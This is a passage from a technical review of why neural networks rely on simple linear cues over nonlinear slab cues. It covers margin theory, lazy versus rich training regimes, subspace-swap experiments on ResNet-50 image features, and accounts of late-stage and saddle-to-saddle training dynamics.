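Just below the threshold, the linear cue alone still has a greater margin than the slab alone, but combining them gives a greater margin than either. At γ = 0.2, the best network has three kinds of unit. Two kinds each respond to one of the positive points, mostly through the slab. The third has a negative output weight and uses the linear cue and a bias. When the two cues disagree, this network follows the slab. Randomising the linear coordinate leaves its accuracy at 100%, while randomising the slab reduces it to 50%, the reverse of what Shah and colleagues measured.

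Adding more slabs doesn't noticeably raise the threshold. The one-slab unit is still available, so the linear solution still fails below 0.30. A unit that uses two slabs equally beats the linear one only below 1/√13, or about 0.28, and a unit that spreads its weight over very many slabs beats it only below about 0.25.

The scale of the data matters more, because a bias acts like an input that is always 1. If the slab values are ±σ instead of ±1, the linear solution stops being the best when γ/σ falls below about 0.29 for small σ, or about 0.58 for very large σ. So a linear cue with γ = 2 satisfies the theorem's condition γ ≥ 1, but the linear solution would not be the best if the slab's positive values were only −5 and +5. The theorem excludes such a slab by requiring −1 and +1 to be possible values for positives.

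So when the linear cue is weak, as in LSN with γ = 0.2, maximising the margin can't explain why a network ignores the slab. Noise coordinates don't change the calculation, because we can put the weights p on examples whose noise is zero. In high enough dimensions, the first few steps of training still favour the linear cue, as Shah and colleagues' theorem describes, but the network with the greatest margin classifies by the slab. If a trained network relies only on the linear cue, training must have stopped before reaching the greatest-margin network or been converging to a different one.

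Noisy LMS-7 is an even clearer case, because a function of the linear coordinate alone misclassifies some examples. Its margin on the full distribution is therefore negative, while any of the slabs gives a positive margin. A network that maximised the margin on that distribution would have to use the slabs. The trained networks did not use them, even after millions of updates, but they saw only a finite sample and could fit most of it by memorising.

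The linear cue in the ordinary LMS datasets has a margin of just 0.1, but these datasets differ from the three-point data with γ = 0.1 because their slabs are no further apart than the classes are on the linear coordinate. In the three-point data, the gap between slabs is five times the gap between the classes on the linear coordinate.

Suppose the data have one linear coordinate, x₁, and one k-slab coordinate. We put equal weight on the points at the facing edges of two neighbouring slabs on the positive side of zero, and on their mirror images across zero. Positives have x₁ = 0.1 and negatives have x₁ = −0.1. The best linear unit scores 0.050, and no unit that uses the slab coordinate scores more. The linear solution therefore has the greatest normalised margin on the full distribution, and this seems to remain true with many slabs. Maximising the margin could therefore explain the results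 on LMS-5, where each cue predicts the label perfectly, although the networks were trained on a finite sample and stopped at a loss of about 0.01.

### What changes in the lazy regime

A lazy network can't concentrate its units in two directions. With long training, it moves towards the maximum margin under a different norm, the one defined by its fixed kernel. Morwani and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds, but only for one specific dataset and a strong linear cue.

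The dataset from the start of this section has x₁ = γy and m = d − 1 slabs that are ±1 for positives and 0 for negatives. On this dataset, swapping the slab coordinates between examples never changes the class predicted by the maximum-margin classifier for the neural tangent kernel, provided that 7 ≤ γ < ε√d. This holds for any small enough ε, once d exceeds some N that may depend on ε.

For a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, the kernel is

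K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(cos θ), with κ(t) = [2t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²)]/π,

where θ is the angle between x and x′. (Each input has an extra coordinate of 1 for the bias.) The classifier is a weighted sum of K(x, xₜ) over the training points xₜ. All the positive points play the same role, so they share one coefficient, and the negative point has another. Morwani and colleagues show that every point lies exactly on the margin, which means that f = 1 on all positives and f = −1 on the negative. These two equations determine the two coefficients.

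They then keep an example's slab values and change only its linear coordinate, ζ. As in the theorem of Hu and colleagues, the kernel is close to linear in high dimensions, so f changes almost linearly with ζ when they start from a positive example. They prove that the prediction becomes negative by ζ = −0.95γ. When they start from a negative example, it becomes positive by ζ = 0.73. An example from the other class has a linear coordinate beyond these points, so the linear coordinate decides the prediction.

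The lower limit of 7 for γ comes from bounds in the proof. Evaluating the same formulas in the limit of large d suggests that a γ of about 2.3 is enough. They also give the outputs themselves, here for γ = 7:

| Linear coordinate from | Slab coordinates from | Output in the lazy regime | Output in the rich limit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a positive | a positive | 1 | 1 |
| a positive | a negative | about 0.24 | 1 |
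| a negative | a positive | about −0.17 | −1 |
| a negative | a negative | −1 | −1 |

The sign of the lazy network's output always follows the linear coordinate, but when the slabs conflict with the linear cue, they reduce the size of the output by about four fifths. The lazy network therefore meets the second condition of low-dimensional dependence only if "≈" means "gives the same prediction", whereas the rich limit meets it exactly.

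The tests of Shah and colleagues would detect this difference. Randomising the slabs would leave the lazy network's accuracy at 100%, and randomising the linear coordinate would lower it to 50%. But with the linear coordinate randomised, the network would rank the examples in the same order as the sum of the linear and slab solutions does on LSN, so the area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.8. Shah and colleagues measured an area of 0.50 on LMS-5, and randomising the slabs did not change the outputs. Their networks ignored the slabs more completely than this lazy classifier does, although the datasets differ.

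A small change to the input can still flip a lazy network's prediction. Changing x₁ by less than 2γ is enough for any example, and γ can be far smaller than √d. Morwani and colleagues point out that a classifier that uses the slabs could have an input margin proportional to √d on the same data.

The lazy solution might also be only a stage in training. Chizat and Bach trained a wide ReLU network on two-dimensional data from very large initial weights, with a standard deviation of 40. The network first approached the maximum-margin classifier for its tangent kernel. With further training, its hidden weights moved, and it ended near the classifier with the largest normalised margin.

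## Do networks trained on real image features depend on few directions?

Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers data whose cues are independent of one another given the label, a condition photographs don't meet. They therefore tested whether networks trained on image features also depend on few directions in the input. In each experiment, a small share of the input's directions determined most of the network's predictions. A second network that could not use those directions was usually almost as accurate. However, a linear classifier would show much of the same pattern, even if it used every cue available to it.

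### The networks and the images

Morwani and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 ReLU units for 20,000 steps on image features instead of pixels. The features came from ResNet-50, a deep network already trained on ImageNet photographs, which computes 2,048 features for each image and stayed fixed during training. They chose this design because practitioners often train a small network on top of a large pretrained one.

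They used four datasets:

- Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are fairly easy to tell apart.
- Binary Imagenette keeps two of these classes, the tench (a fish) and the English springer (a dog).
- Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds, with most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.
- MNIST-CIFAR, which Shah and colleagues built, joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half gives the label.

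The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 adds the whole of ImageNet, with 8,000 hidden units.

### Finding the directions

In the rich regime, the theorem predicts that the hidden weights end up along a single line. After a finite training time this can only be roughly true, so Morwani and colleagues needed a measure of how many directions the weights occupy. A matrix of hidden weights has a set of perpendicular singular directions in the input. The singular value σ of a direction v measures how much weight the hidden units together put on it:

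σ² = Σⱼ (wⱼ·v)².

If pᵢ is the share of direction i in the total of all the σ², the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

It equals k when k directions have equal shares and the others have none. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. With 100 hidden units, the maximum is 100.

In the rich regime, the effective rank fell sharply towards the end of training. Morwani and colleagues therefore took the singular directions with the largest singular values as the subspace P. The effective rank also fell in networks with two and three hidden layers, though less in the layers nearest the input.

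In the lazy regime the effective rank stayed high throughout, so the weights did not point to any small subspace. Morwani and colleagues searched for one instead. They kept the trained network fixed and chose P, with a given number of dimensions, to minimise the average over the training examples of

L(f(Px), y) + λ L(f(P⊥x), uniform),

where L is the logistic loss, or its version for several classes. The first term is small when the part of the input inside P is enough to predict the right class. The second is small when the part outside P leads the network to give every class the same probability.

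### What the swaps did

The table gives the results from the February 2023 version, in percent. The last column is the length of the change in the network's outputs, divided by the length of the original outputs.

| Dataset and regime | Directions in P | Accuracy | Accuracy, rest swapped | Accuracy, P swapped | Output change, rest swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette, rich | 1 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 49.53 | 28.57 |
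| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 79.52 | 75.89 | 9.33 | 33.64 |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 91.88 | 91.47 | 62.51 | 25.24 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, rich | 1 | 99.69 | 94.15 | 55.20 | 38.97 |
| Binary Imagenette, lazy | 1 | 92.75 | 90.07 | 52.09 | 36.94 |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 79.97 | 68.25 | 11.92 | 55.99 |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 90.46 | 89.67 | 62.44 | 36.89 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, lazy | 2 | 99.74 | 99.45 | 49.83 | 24.90 |

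On binary Imagenette, the rich network's predictions depend almost entirely on one direction out of 2,048. Replacing an image's component along that direction with the one from a different image reduces accuracy to chance, while replacing the other 2,047 components reduces it by three points.

The 62.5% accuracy on Waterbirds after the swap is at the level of chance, which is above 50% because the two classes are not equally common. If a quarter of the images show waterbirds and the network assigns a quarter of all images to that class, a prediction based on an unrelated image is right with probability 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%. As a rough check of this proportion, Morwani and colleagues report in the conference version that swapping the three directions changed 35.96% of the predictions. If only those directions mattered and the network assigned a share q of images to the waterbirds, the rate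 would be 2q(1 − q), so q would be about 23.5%. If waterbirds also made up 23.5% of the images, chance accuracy would be about 64%. The 62.5% is also well below the 76% or so that a classifier would reach by always answering "landbird".

Morwani and colleagues weight the Waterbirds test images by how common each combination of bird and background is in training. A network that relied on the background alone would also score highly, so the swap does not show whether the three directions follow the bird or the background.

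The outputs depend on the directions outside P more than the accuracies suggest. In the rich regime, swapping those directions changed the outputs by 25% to 39%. Swapping P itself changed them by 92% to 106%, about as much as swapping the whole image would. With two equally common classes and outputs of equal size, half of the whole-image swaps change nothing and half reverse the output, a change of 200%, so the average change is 100%. In the theorem, the directions outside P have no effect, and the slabs had none on LMS-5.

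The conference version accordingly relaxes the definition, requiring only that the predicted class, rather than the outputs, stay the same with probability at least 1 − ε₁. The second model's accuracy must lie within ε₂ of the first's. The conference version also replaces the randomised accuracies with the share of predictions that change, which is a stricter measure because some changes correct a mistake. On Imagenette in the rich regime, swapping the rest changed 12% of the predictions, although accuracy had fallen by less than four points.

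For Waterbirds in the lazy regime, the two versions report results that are hard to reconcile. The first reports that swapping everything outside six directions lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and the second reports that it changed 20.7% of the predictions. With a drop of 0.8 points, at most 19.9% of the predictions could have changed, even if the swap had corrected every mistake. The weighting of the test images might explain the difference if it was applied only to the accuracies.

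### Would any good classifier pass the test?

A linear classifier for K classes computes K weighted sums of the features, and only the differences between them affect the prediction. It therefore depends on at most K − 1 directions, which is one for two classes and nine for ten. Swapping the components along all other directions changes none of its predictions. In the rich regime, the networks trained on the small datasets needed one to three directions for two classes and ten for ten classes, and their predictions still depended somewhat on the remaining directions.

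These networks were close to linear. Morwani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the decision boundary in the plane of the two largest singular directions, and it gave the same classification as the network in 96% of cases for binary Imagenette and 97% for Waterbirds. The features make this more likely, because ResNet-50 had already learned to separate the Imagenette classes during its own training. With so few classes, the small number of directions shows little beyond the fact that the network is nearly linear.

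ImageNet is a better test because it has a thousand classes, for which a linear classifier could use 999 directions. In the rich regime, 150 directions preserved 87% of the network's predictions. But many ImageNet classes resemble one another, so a linear classifier might also keep most of its predictions with 150 directions. Morwani and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The definition's third condition requires that the discarded directions could have predicted the label, which is meant to rule out the harmless cases. To test it, Morwani and colleagues removed P from the inputs and trained a second network on what remained. The table shows the conference version's results for the rich regime. The last column is the correlation between the two networks' outputs among images of the same class.

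| Dataset | Directions removed | First network's accuracy | Second network's accuracy | Correlation within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.35% | 91.35% | 0.91 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.67% | 71.93% | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 90.29% | 89.92% | 0.94 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.69% | 98.95% | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 72.02% | 69.63% | 0.93 |

(It is odd that the networks did only a little better on ten easy classes than on all thousand. The Imagenette features may have come from images prepared in some other way.)

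The second network's accuracy proves that the discarded directions contain information about the class, but the first network did not necessarily ignore a cue, because one direction can combine many cues. Each cue has its own direction in the slab data, but this is not guaranteed in image features.

A classifier can depend on a single direction even when the directions it ignores predict the label almost as well. As a made-up example, suppose the input consists of 901 weak cues, each equal to the label plus independent Gaussian noise. One of them, the clean cue, has a thirtieth of the others' noise variance. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier weights each cue in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the clean cue gets a weight of 30 and each of the other 900 gets 1. This classifier depends on a single direction, so swapping all the others doesn't change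 its output. Suppose a second classifier gives the clean cue a weight of −30 and each of the rest a weight of 1. Its weights are perpendicular to the first classifier's, since −30 × 30 + 900 = 0, so it uses only parts of the input that the first ignores. If the noise level makes the first classifier right 93% of the time, the second is right 91.6% of the time, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.94 within each class.

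These numbers are close to those for binary Imagenette, even though the first classifier ignores nothing. Real image features may not work this way, but the swaps and the second network's accuracy cannot rule out that they do.

For the data covered by their theorem, Morwani and colleagues prove that the two networks' outputs are independent within a class, because the second network has to use entirely different coordinates. On the image features, however, the outputs had correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. The less accurate network also made between 79% and 94% of the more accurate network's mistakes. So the second network mostly found the same information again in other directions.

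The second network also provides little evidence of an ignored nonlinear cue. Its boundary was more bent than the first network's, but a straight line still agreed with it on 95% of cases for binary Imagenette and 93% for Waterbirds. At least in the plane that Morwani and colleagues examined, most of the structure the first network ignored was also linear.

### When the weights contain a cue that the output ignores

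MNIST-CIFAR is the only dataset here with two known cues, a digit and a photograph. Shah and colleagues found that the predictions of networks trained on its pixels depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect. Morwani and colleagues do not report whether their single direction corresponds to the digit, or whether their second network uses the photograph.

David Yunis examined the weights and outputs of such networks in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. He trained a four-layer network on the pixels and then replaced one half of each image with a half from the other class. A network that relies entirely on the replaced half then gets every image wrong; with a random replacement, it would get half of them right. After ordinary training, replacing the digit caused errors on nearly 100% of the images, and replacing the photograph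 had almost no effect. Consistent with this, the two largest singular directions of the first layer's weights were digit detectors, with little signal in the half that receives the photograph.

Yunis obtained networks that used the photographs, but only by changing the training. He trained a series of networks, preventing each from using the three largest singular directions of every weight matrix in the earlier ones. Later networks in the series misclassified more than 70% of images when he replaced the photograph, and their first layers responded more strongly to the photograph half of the image. They also made more errors on ordinary validation images. A network can therefore be made to rely more on the photograph, which is consistent with the finding that a normally trained network disregards it.

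He also checked whether the middle layers contained information that did not show in the outputs. A linear classifier using the middle layers of five networks early in the series could tell cars from trucks with 65% accuracy. For five late networks the figure was 69%, with a spread of about four points. The early networks relied almost entirely on the digit, but some information about the photograph still reached their middle layers. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high because the added classifier is nearly as large as the network. Even random weights pass on part of their input, so the 65% need not come from anything the networks learned.

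In a two-layer network, the formulas show how the weights can contain a cue that has no effect on the output. The singular value of a direction v depends on the sum of (wⱼ·v)², in which every hidden unit counts positively. If all the units are active, moving the input one unit along v changes the output by

Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·v),

in which the units can cancel.

Suppose a network has 100 active units with output weights of +1 or −1, and its input has two cues. Every unit has a weight of size 1 on cue A, with signs chosen so that the units' contributions to the output cancel. Cue A then has a singular value of 10 but no effect on the output. Every unit has a weight of size 0.1 on cue B, with the same sign as its output weight. Cue B has a singular value of 1, but raising cue B by 1 raises the output by 10. Cue A accounts for 99% of the squared input weights and the effective rank is 1.06, so someone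 inspecting these weights would wrongly conclude that the output depends on A alone rather than B.

A swap test would detect the mistake, so the low effective rank in the rich regime needed the swaps to support it. Cancellation may also explain the results in the lazy regime, where the random starting weights still cover every direction after training but their contributions to the output largely cancel. The effective rank can therefore remain high even though a few directions determine most of the predictions.

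## When does the network go on to learn a nonlinear cue?

Whether the network goes on to learn a nonlinear cue depends on how much error the linear cue leaves. If the linear cue classifies every example correctly, the network's weight on a slab cue can still grow, but so slowly that training usually ends before the network relies on it. If no linear classifier helps, the network learns nonlinear cues from the start. Existing accounts give different predictions for a linear cue that is right most of the time.

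### After the linear cue fits every example

Gradient descent multiplies each example's contribution to a hidden weight by the slope of the loss on that example. Suppose a network trained on LSN already classifies by the linear cue, so that y f(x) has the same value q on every example. The slope of the hinge loss is 1 until q reaches 1, and then 0. The slope of the logistic loss is 1/(1 + e^q), which nearly equals the loss when the loss is small.

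The two kinds of positive example push most units' slab weights in opposite directions and cancel, as in the first steps of training. A unit that responds to only one kind, and to no negatives, is an exception. If its output weight is v, its slab weight grows at v/4 times the slope. With output weights fixed at ±1/√k, as in the theorem of Shah and colleagues, q grows at 1/4 times the same slope, so the slab weight gains v each time q rises by 1.

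The table shows how long this takes with the logistic loss, assuming such units are too rare to affect q. A step of size 1 advances time by 1.

| Logistic loss | q | Time | Slab weight gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1 | 11 | v |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 410 | 4.6v |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 40,000 | 9.2v |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 4,000,000 | 13.8v |

With the hinge loss, q reaches 1 after four units of time, and the slab weight permanently stops growing. With the logistic loss, the slab weight keeps growing, but each gain of 4.6v takes about a hundred times as long as the one before. It never catches up with the linear weight, because units that respond to all the positives gain 2v of linear weight for every v of slab weight.

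Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, saw this slowdown when they simulated a network of four units. Training had almost stopped after about 16,000 steps, so they then doubled the learning rate roughly every 500 steps to see where training would end.

The slow growth matters most when the linear cue is weak. On the three-point data with linear values ±γ and slab values of 0 and ±1, the network with the greatest normalised margin uses the slab if γ is below 0.30. Training could therefore eventually replace the linear solution, but this may take extremely long. When both layers train, a unit's growth rate is proportional to its score, the quantity from the margin calculation. At γ = 0.2, the best slab unit scores 1.37 times as much as the best linear unit. Starting from a loss of 0.01, the network's outputs would have to grow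 about 500-fold, and the loss fall to around 10^−1000, before the slab units gained a factor of ten on the linear units. The slab units would make the same gain by a loss of about 2 × 10^−9 at γ = 0.1, and by a loss of 0.0003 at γ = 0.05. This rough calculation assumes that some units already point along the slab, which may not be true on high-dimensional data.

### When no linear classifier helps

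Tsoy and Konstantinov study data that may not be linearly separable. Their two-layer networks have no biases and train by gradient flow on the logistic loss, from small starting weights with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖. They replace the ReLU with a very slightly smoothed version, and their proof needs an odd number of input coordinates.

As on symmetric data, the units do not affect one another while the weights are tiny. A single function then governs all of them:

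G(w) = average of ½ y φ(w·x) over the data.

Each unit follows da/dt = G(w) and dw/dt = a∇G(w). A unit therefore turns towards a direction where G is large if its output weight is positive, and towards one where G is very negative if its output weight is negative. Once the unit points along a direction u, its weights grow like exp(|G(u)| × time).

The units along the directions with the largest |G| outgrow the others. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, as the starting weights shrink, these units dominate the network, whatever its width. The number of units needed to find any one of these directions depends on the data and grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that, until its weights reach a moderate, fixed size, the network behaves like a small network with one unit for each of these directions, provided that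 no example is almost perpendicular to any of them.

On the three LSN points, |G| is 0.25 for the linear directions and about 0.18 for the best direction that uses the slab, so by these theorems the linear units grow faster. By the time they have grown a thousandfold, a slab unit has grown only about 130-fold. After millionfold growth, the linear units are ahead by a factor of nearly 60, so smaller starting weights make the linear cue more dominant.

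With linear values ±γ, |G| is γ/4 for the linear directions and √(1 + γ²)/8 for the best slab direction. The slab units therefore grow faster at the start when γ is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. For networks without biases, the linear solution also stops having the greatest normalised margin on these points when γ falls below this value, because both calculations give the examples the same weights. But with many noise coordinates, a random unit is unlikely to start near the slab direction, so the theorem might favour the slab only for extremely wide networks.

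Tsoy and Konstantinov identify the directions exactly for data with an XOR pattern. Positives cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), negatives cluster around (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the data may have more coordinates. The dataset must stay the same when the first two coordinates are swapped or when either one changes sign. These networks have no biases, and a linear classifier without a bias does no better than chance on this data. With a nonzero threshold, a linear classifier could get three of the four clusters right. Each of the first two coordinates is a 3-slab cue, since the first is near 0 for negatives and near ±1 for positives, and the second is near 0 for positives and near ±1 for negatives.

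If the clusters are tight enough, |G| is largest in exactly four directions, which point at the four clusters. The probability that the network finds all of them is at least about 1 − 4(3/4)^m for m units, or nearly 99% for 20 units. Four equally strong units along these directions compute

φ(x₁) + φ(−x₁) − φ(x₂) − φ(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|,

which uses both slabs. With no linear cue to compete with, a network from small starting weights learns nonlinear cues immediately, and neither slab crowds out the other.

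The bias towards a few directions then grows stronger. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that if the corresponding four-unit network ends up with equally strong units pointing exactly at the clusters, a large network with small enough starting weights does the same, and everything else in it becomes negligible relative to these directions. They do not prove that the four-unit network reaches this end state. But they prove, for very tight clusters and starting sizes within a certain range, that it classifies every example correctly at some point, and that this end state is a strict local maximum of the normalised margin. In their simulations, units whose starting sizes differed by a factor of 1,000 ended up nearly equal. When they trained an ordinary ReLU network with 4,096 units on such data, almost all of its units lined up with the four directions.

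"Simplicity bias" here means that a few directions dominate the network. On XOR data those directions include every useful cue, so the result shows that networks can forget, but not that they ignore a cue that predicts the label.

### What an image network forgets

Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for this kind of forgetting in images, using a ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR pairs. The digit always matched the photograph's class in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. They trained a ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, for 256 epochs (passes over the data) from starting weights 32 times smaller than usual. To measure how much usable information about the photographs the network's last-layer features contained, they fitted a linear classifier to those features at intervals, using test images labelled by photograph.

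The classifier's accuracy on the photographs peaked at about 45%, whereas the same training on photographs alone gives about 90%. Features from the digit-and-photograph network predicted the digit with about 99% accuracy. With lightly regularised classifiers, accuracy on the photographs then fell by 8.1 ± 0.8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times larger. The features therefore still encoded the photographs, but much more weakly than the digits.

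This is consistent with the theory of late training, though the training also included weight decay, which can shrink unused features directly. The drop was 6.4 points with ordinary starting weights. It disappeared when the digit did not match the photograph in 5% of the training images. Perhaps the mismatched images kept the loss gradient from vanishing, so the photographs remained useful.

### When the linear cue leaves errors

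Remaining error does not always lead a network to learn a cue that could correct it. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove a theorem that shows why for regression in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their labels are numbers instead of classes, y = β·x + noise, and they train a bias-free ReLU network on the squared error by gradient flow from small starting weights. The network can be wide enough to fit every noisy label exactly, yet with enough examples it stops at a nearly linear function and leaves the noise unfitted, however long it trains.

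Early alignment is the cause. The units with positive output weights all end up pointing close to β, so they respond to the same examples, those with β·x > 0. These units then stop moving when

average of (y − f(x)) x over those examples = 0.

This is the condition for an ordinary least-squares fit. Individual errors remain, but their effects on each unit cancel. The same is true of the negative units on the other side. Fitting the noise would require units that respond to only some of the examples on one side, and after alignment the network has none. Adding more units doesn't help, because they align too.

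The theorem requires on the order of d³ log d examples and assumes that inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero and never lie almost perpendicular to β. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the condition on perpendicular inputs in their experiments and still found a threshold. With five input dimensions, the networks fitted the training data exactly when there were up to about 3,000 examples, but not when there were more. With ten dimensions, the threshold was about 25,000, though they ran few experiments at that size. Both thresholds are close to 25d³.

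Stopping early in this sense improves test error when the unfitted part is noise. With n examples, the excess error of least squares shrinks in proportion to d/n, while that of a network that fits the noise may not shrink to zero. Stopping would increase test error if the unfitted part contained a useful pattern. However, alignment does not always restrict the network to a linear function. When the labels came from a network of five ReLU units, the trained network again left the noise unfitted but closely matched those five units.

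Slabs can escape notice through a similar cancellation. Consider a unit trained with the hinge loss on Noisy LMS-7, where the linear cue is 95% accurate. Suppose it responds to the sign of the linear coordinate, with small weights wⱼ on the slabs that tilt its threshold slightly. The tilt only affects examples in the narrow band where the linear coordinate is unrelated to the label. These examples lie evenly across the band, so the average push on slab weight wᵢ is proportional to

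Σⱼ wⱼ · E[y xᵢ xⱼ].

Every term is zero. The terms for two different slabs are zero because the slabs are independent given the label and average zero in both classes. The terms for a single slab are zero because the 7-slab has the same variance in both classes. On average, the errors therefore don't push the unit towards any slab until the tilt extends beyond the band.

This could explain why networks with strong weight decay stayed at 95% accuracy after 10 million updates. Networks with less weight decay memorised the examples instead, but they had only 40,000. If the threshold of 25d³ carried over to this task, it would be about 3 million examples for 50 coordinates, so we would expect memorisation at 40,000.

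### From one simple solution to the next

Networks often leave a simple solution after a while, as Nakkiran and colleagues' networks did when they improved on the linear classifier. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes this kind of training as a series of moves between saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Near a saddle, the loss barely changes for a long time and then drops quickly.

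Saddles arise because a wide network can reproduce every narrower one. If a one-unit ReLU network is at its best fit, splitting its unit into two proportional units that together contribute the same output leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. But the wider network can usually fit better if its two units differ, so this point is typically a saddle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that proportional ReLU units stay proportional under gradient flow. A wide network whose units form h proportional groups therefore trains like a network of h units. It approaches the best fit for h units, stays near it for a while, and leaves when another group forms. For ReLU networks, each stage adds kinks to the function.

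Zhang and colleagues derive why groups form one at a time, but only for networks simpler than ReLU networks. In a linear network, the weights grow along each direction at a rate set by how strongly that direction correlates with the labels. If the second direction grows half as fast as the first and both start at 0.0001, the second has reached only 0.01 when the first reaches 1. When a unit's response is quadratic in its weights, the largest unit grows so much faster than the rest that the units become large one by one. For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddles and the paths between them exist, and show a simulation that follows them. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that deep networks have a related preference, in which the best route away from the starting saddle gives the deeper layers weights dominated by a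 single direction.

This staged learning happens only if the weights start close to a configuration with fewer effective units than a perfect fit requires, and the path away from each saddle adds only a few more. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus or remove them. Longer training doesn't necessarily make up for large starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks with SGD at a low learning rate. All the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data, but their test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points with the scale of the starting weights. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this difference essentially unchanged.

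### More data instead of more time

Marty and colleagues look at the number of examples instead of the length of training. In their compression account, if describing a rule takes L bits and correcting it takes an average of D bits per example, an ideal learner with N examples prefers the complex rule to the simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

A less accurate simple cue brings the switch forward, and a more complicated alternative delays it.

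To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, and was a simpler cue but usually a less accurate one. In other versions, the network could use watermarks, which were highly predictive but required memorising many patterns. To estimate L, they trained a network on data in which only one cue was informative, adding examples in stages. They measured how much higher the network's loss on each new batch was than the final network's loss, and added up the differences. A cue that a network learns from few examples therefore has a short description.

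They then trained networks on all the cues together and shuffled one cue at a time to find the dataset size at which the networks began to rely more on another cue. Across datasets with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. The networks switched cues more gradually than the theory's ideal learner, which drops one cue entirely when it adopts another.

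The result is strong evidence that the competition between cues is predictable, but weaker evidence that networks compress data in any deeper sense, because the description lengths come from how quickly similar networks learn each cue. Marty and colleagues also acknowledge that their candidate rules each use separate cues, whereas real networks can combine several partly accurate ones.

More data can also make a network less reliable. In the watermark experiments, networks relied most on the digit's shape when trained on datasets of intermediate size, and switched to the watermarks when trained on larger ones. If the watermarks later stopped predicting the label, a network trained on the intermediate amount of data would do better than one trained on more.

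### Where the accounts differ on linear-plus-slab data

Under all these accounts, the network should keep using a strong linear cue that predicts every label. The loss gradient fades before the network can learn the slab cue. The linear solution needs only two effective units, so there is no later saddle to leave. In the compression account, both rules have D = 0 and the slab rule has a longer description, so no amount of data justifies switching to it.

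They differ when the linear cue makes errors. On Noisy LMS-7, the linear rule needs about 0.1 bits of corrections per example and a slab rule needs none. The compression account predicts a switch to the slab rule once 0.1 times the number of examples exceeds that rule's extra description length in bits. Networks trained without the linear cue learned the slabs from 40,000 examples. If each of those examples took at most about one extra bit to encode, the extra description length is at most about 40,000 bits, and networks trained with the linear cue should switch by about 400,000 examples. Any length above about 4,000 bits would also explain why those networks had not switched at 40,000 examples.

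The alignment argument suggests the opposite. With more data, the average push on an aligned unit's slab weights gets closer to its expected value of zero, and memorising becomes harder. A network trained on several million examples might then keep a straight boundary and stay at 95% accuracy on both training data and new examples. In the saddle account, the linear solution is a plateau that the network should leave if extra units can lower the loss, but this doesn't tell us whether those units would learn a slab or memorise examples. Without an average push towards the slabs, the network could also stay on the plateau for longer than any practical training run.

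Training on 400,000 and then several million examples of Noisy LMS-7 would distinguish the compression account from the alignment argument. Giving the slabs a different variance in each class would also do this, because the terms E[y xᵢ²] would no longer be zero. If the cancellation that makes these terms zero is holding the network back, the network should then start to learn a slab without more data.

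## Which changes to training make a network use both cues?

Two changes to training have worked on some data. One is to remove the directions that a first network relies on and train a second network on what is left. The other is to replace gradient descent with an optimiser, such as Adam or Muon, that moves weights with small gradients about as fast as weights with large ones. Such optimisers can also do harm, and Adam's advantage probably depends on how the cues line up with the input coordinates. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on perturbed inputs, do not make networks use the slabs.

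### Averaging networks and perturbing their inputs

Averaging networks helps when they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data made only of 5-slabs, with so few examples that each network reached about 75% accuracy. Networks with different random starting weights learned to use different slabs. Averaging five networks raised accuracy by about 15 points, and averaging ten raised it by about 20. These gains are almost exactly what independent mistakes would produce. If each network is independently right 75% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of ten is right 95% of the time, with ties decided at random.

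Averaging several networks did not improve accuracy when the data contained a linear cue. Shah and colleagues used a version of Noisy LMS-7 in which the linear coordinate was uninformative for half of the examples, so a threshold on that coordinate could reach only 75% accuracy. Averages of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every network relied on the linear cue and got the same examples wrong. More varied mistakes would not have helped either, because a network that ignores the slabs can only guess on the uninformative half, and averaging guesses does not make them more accurate.

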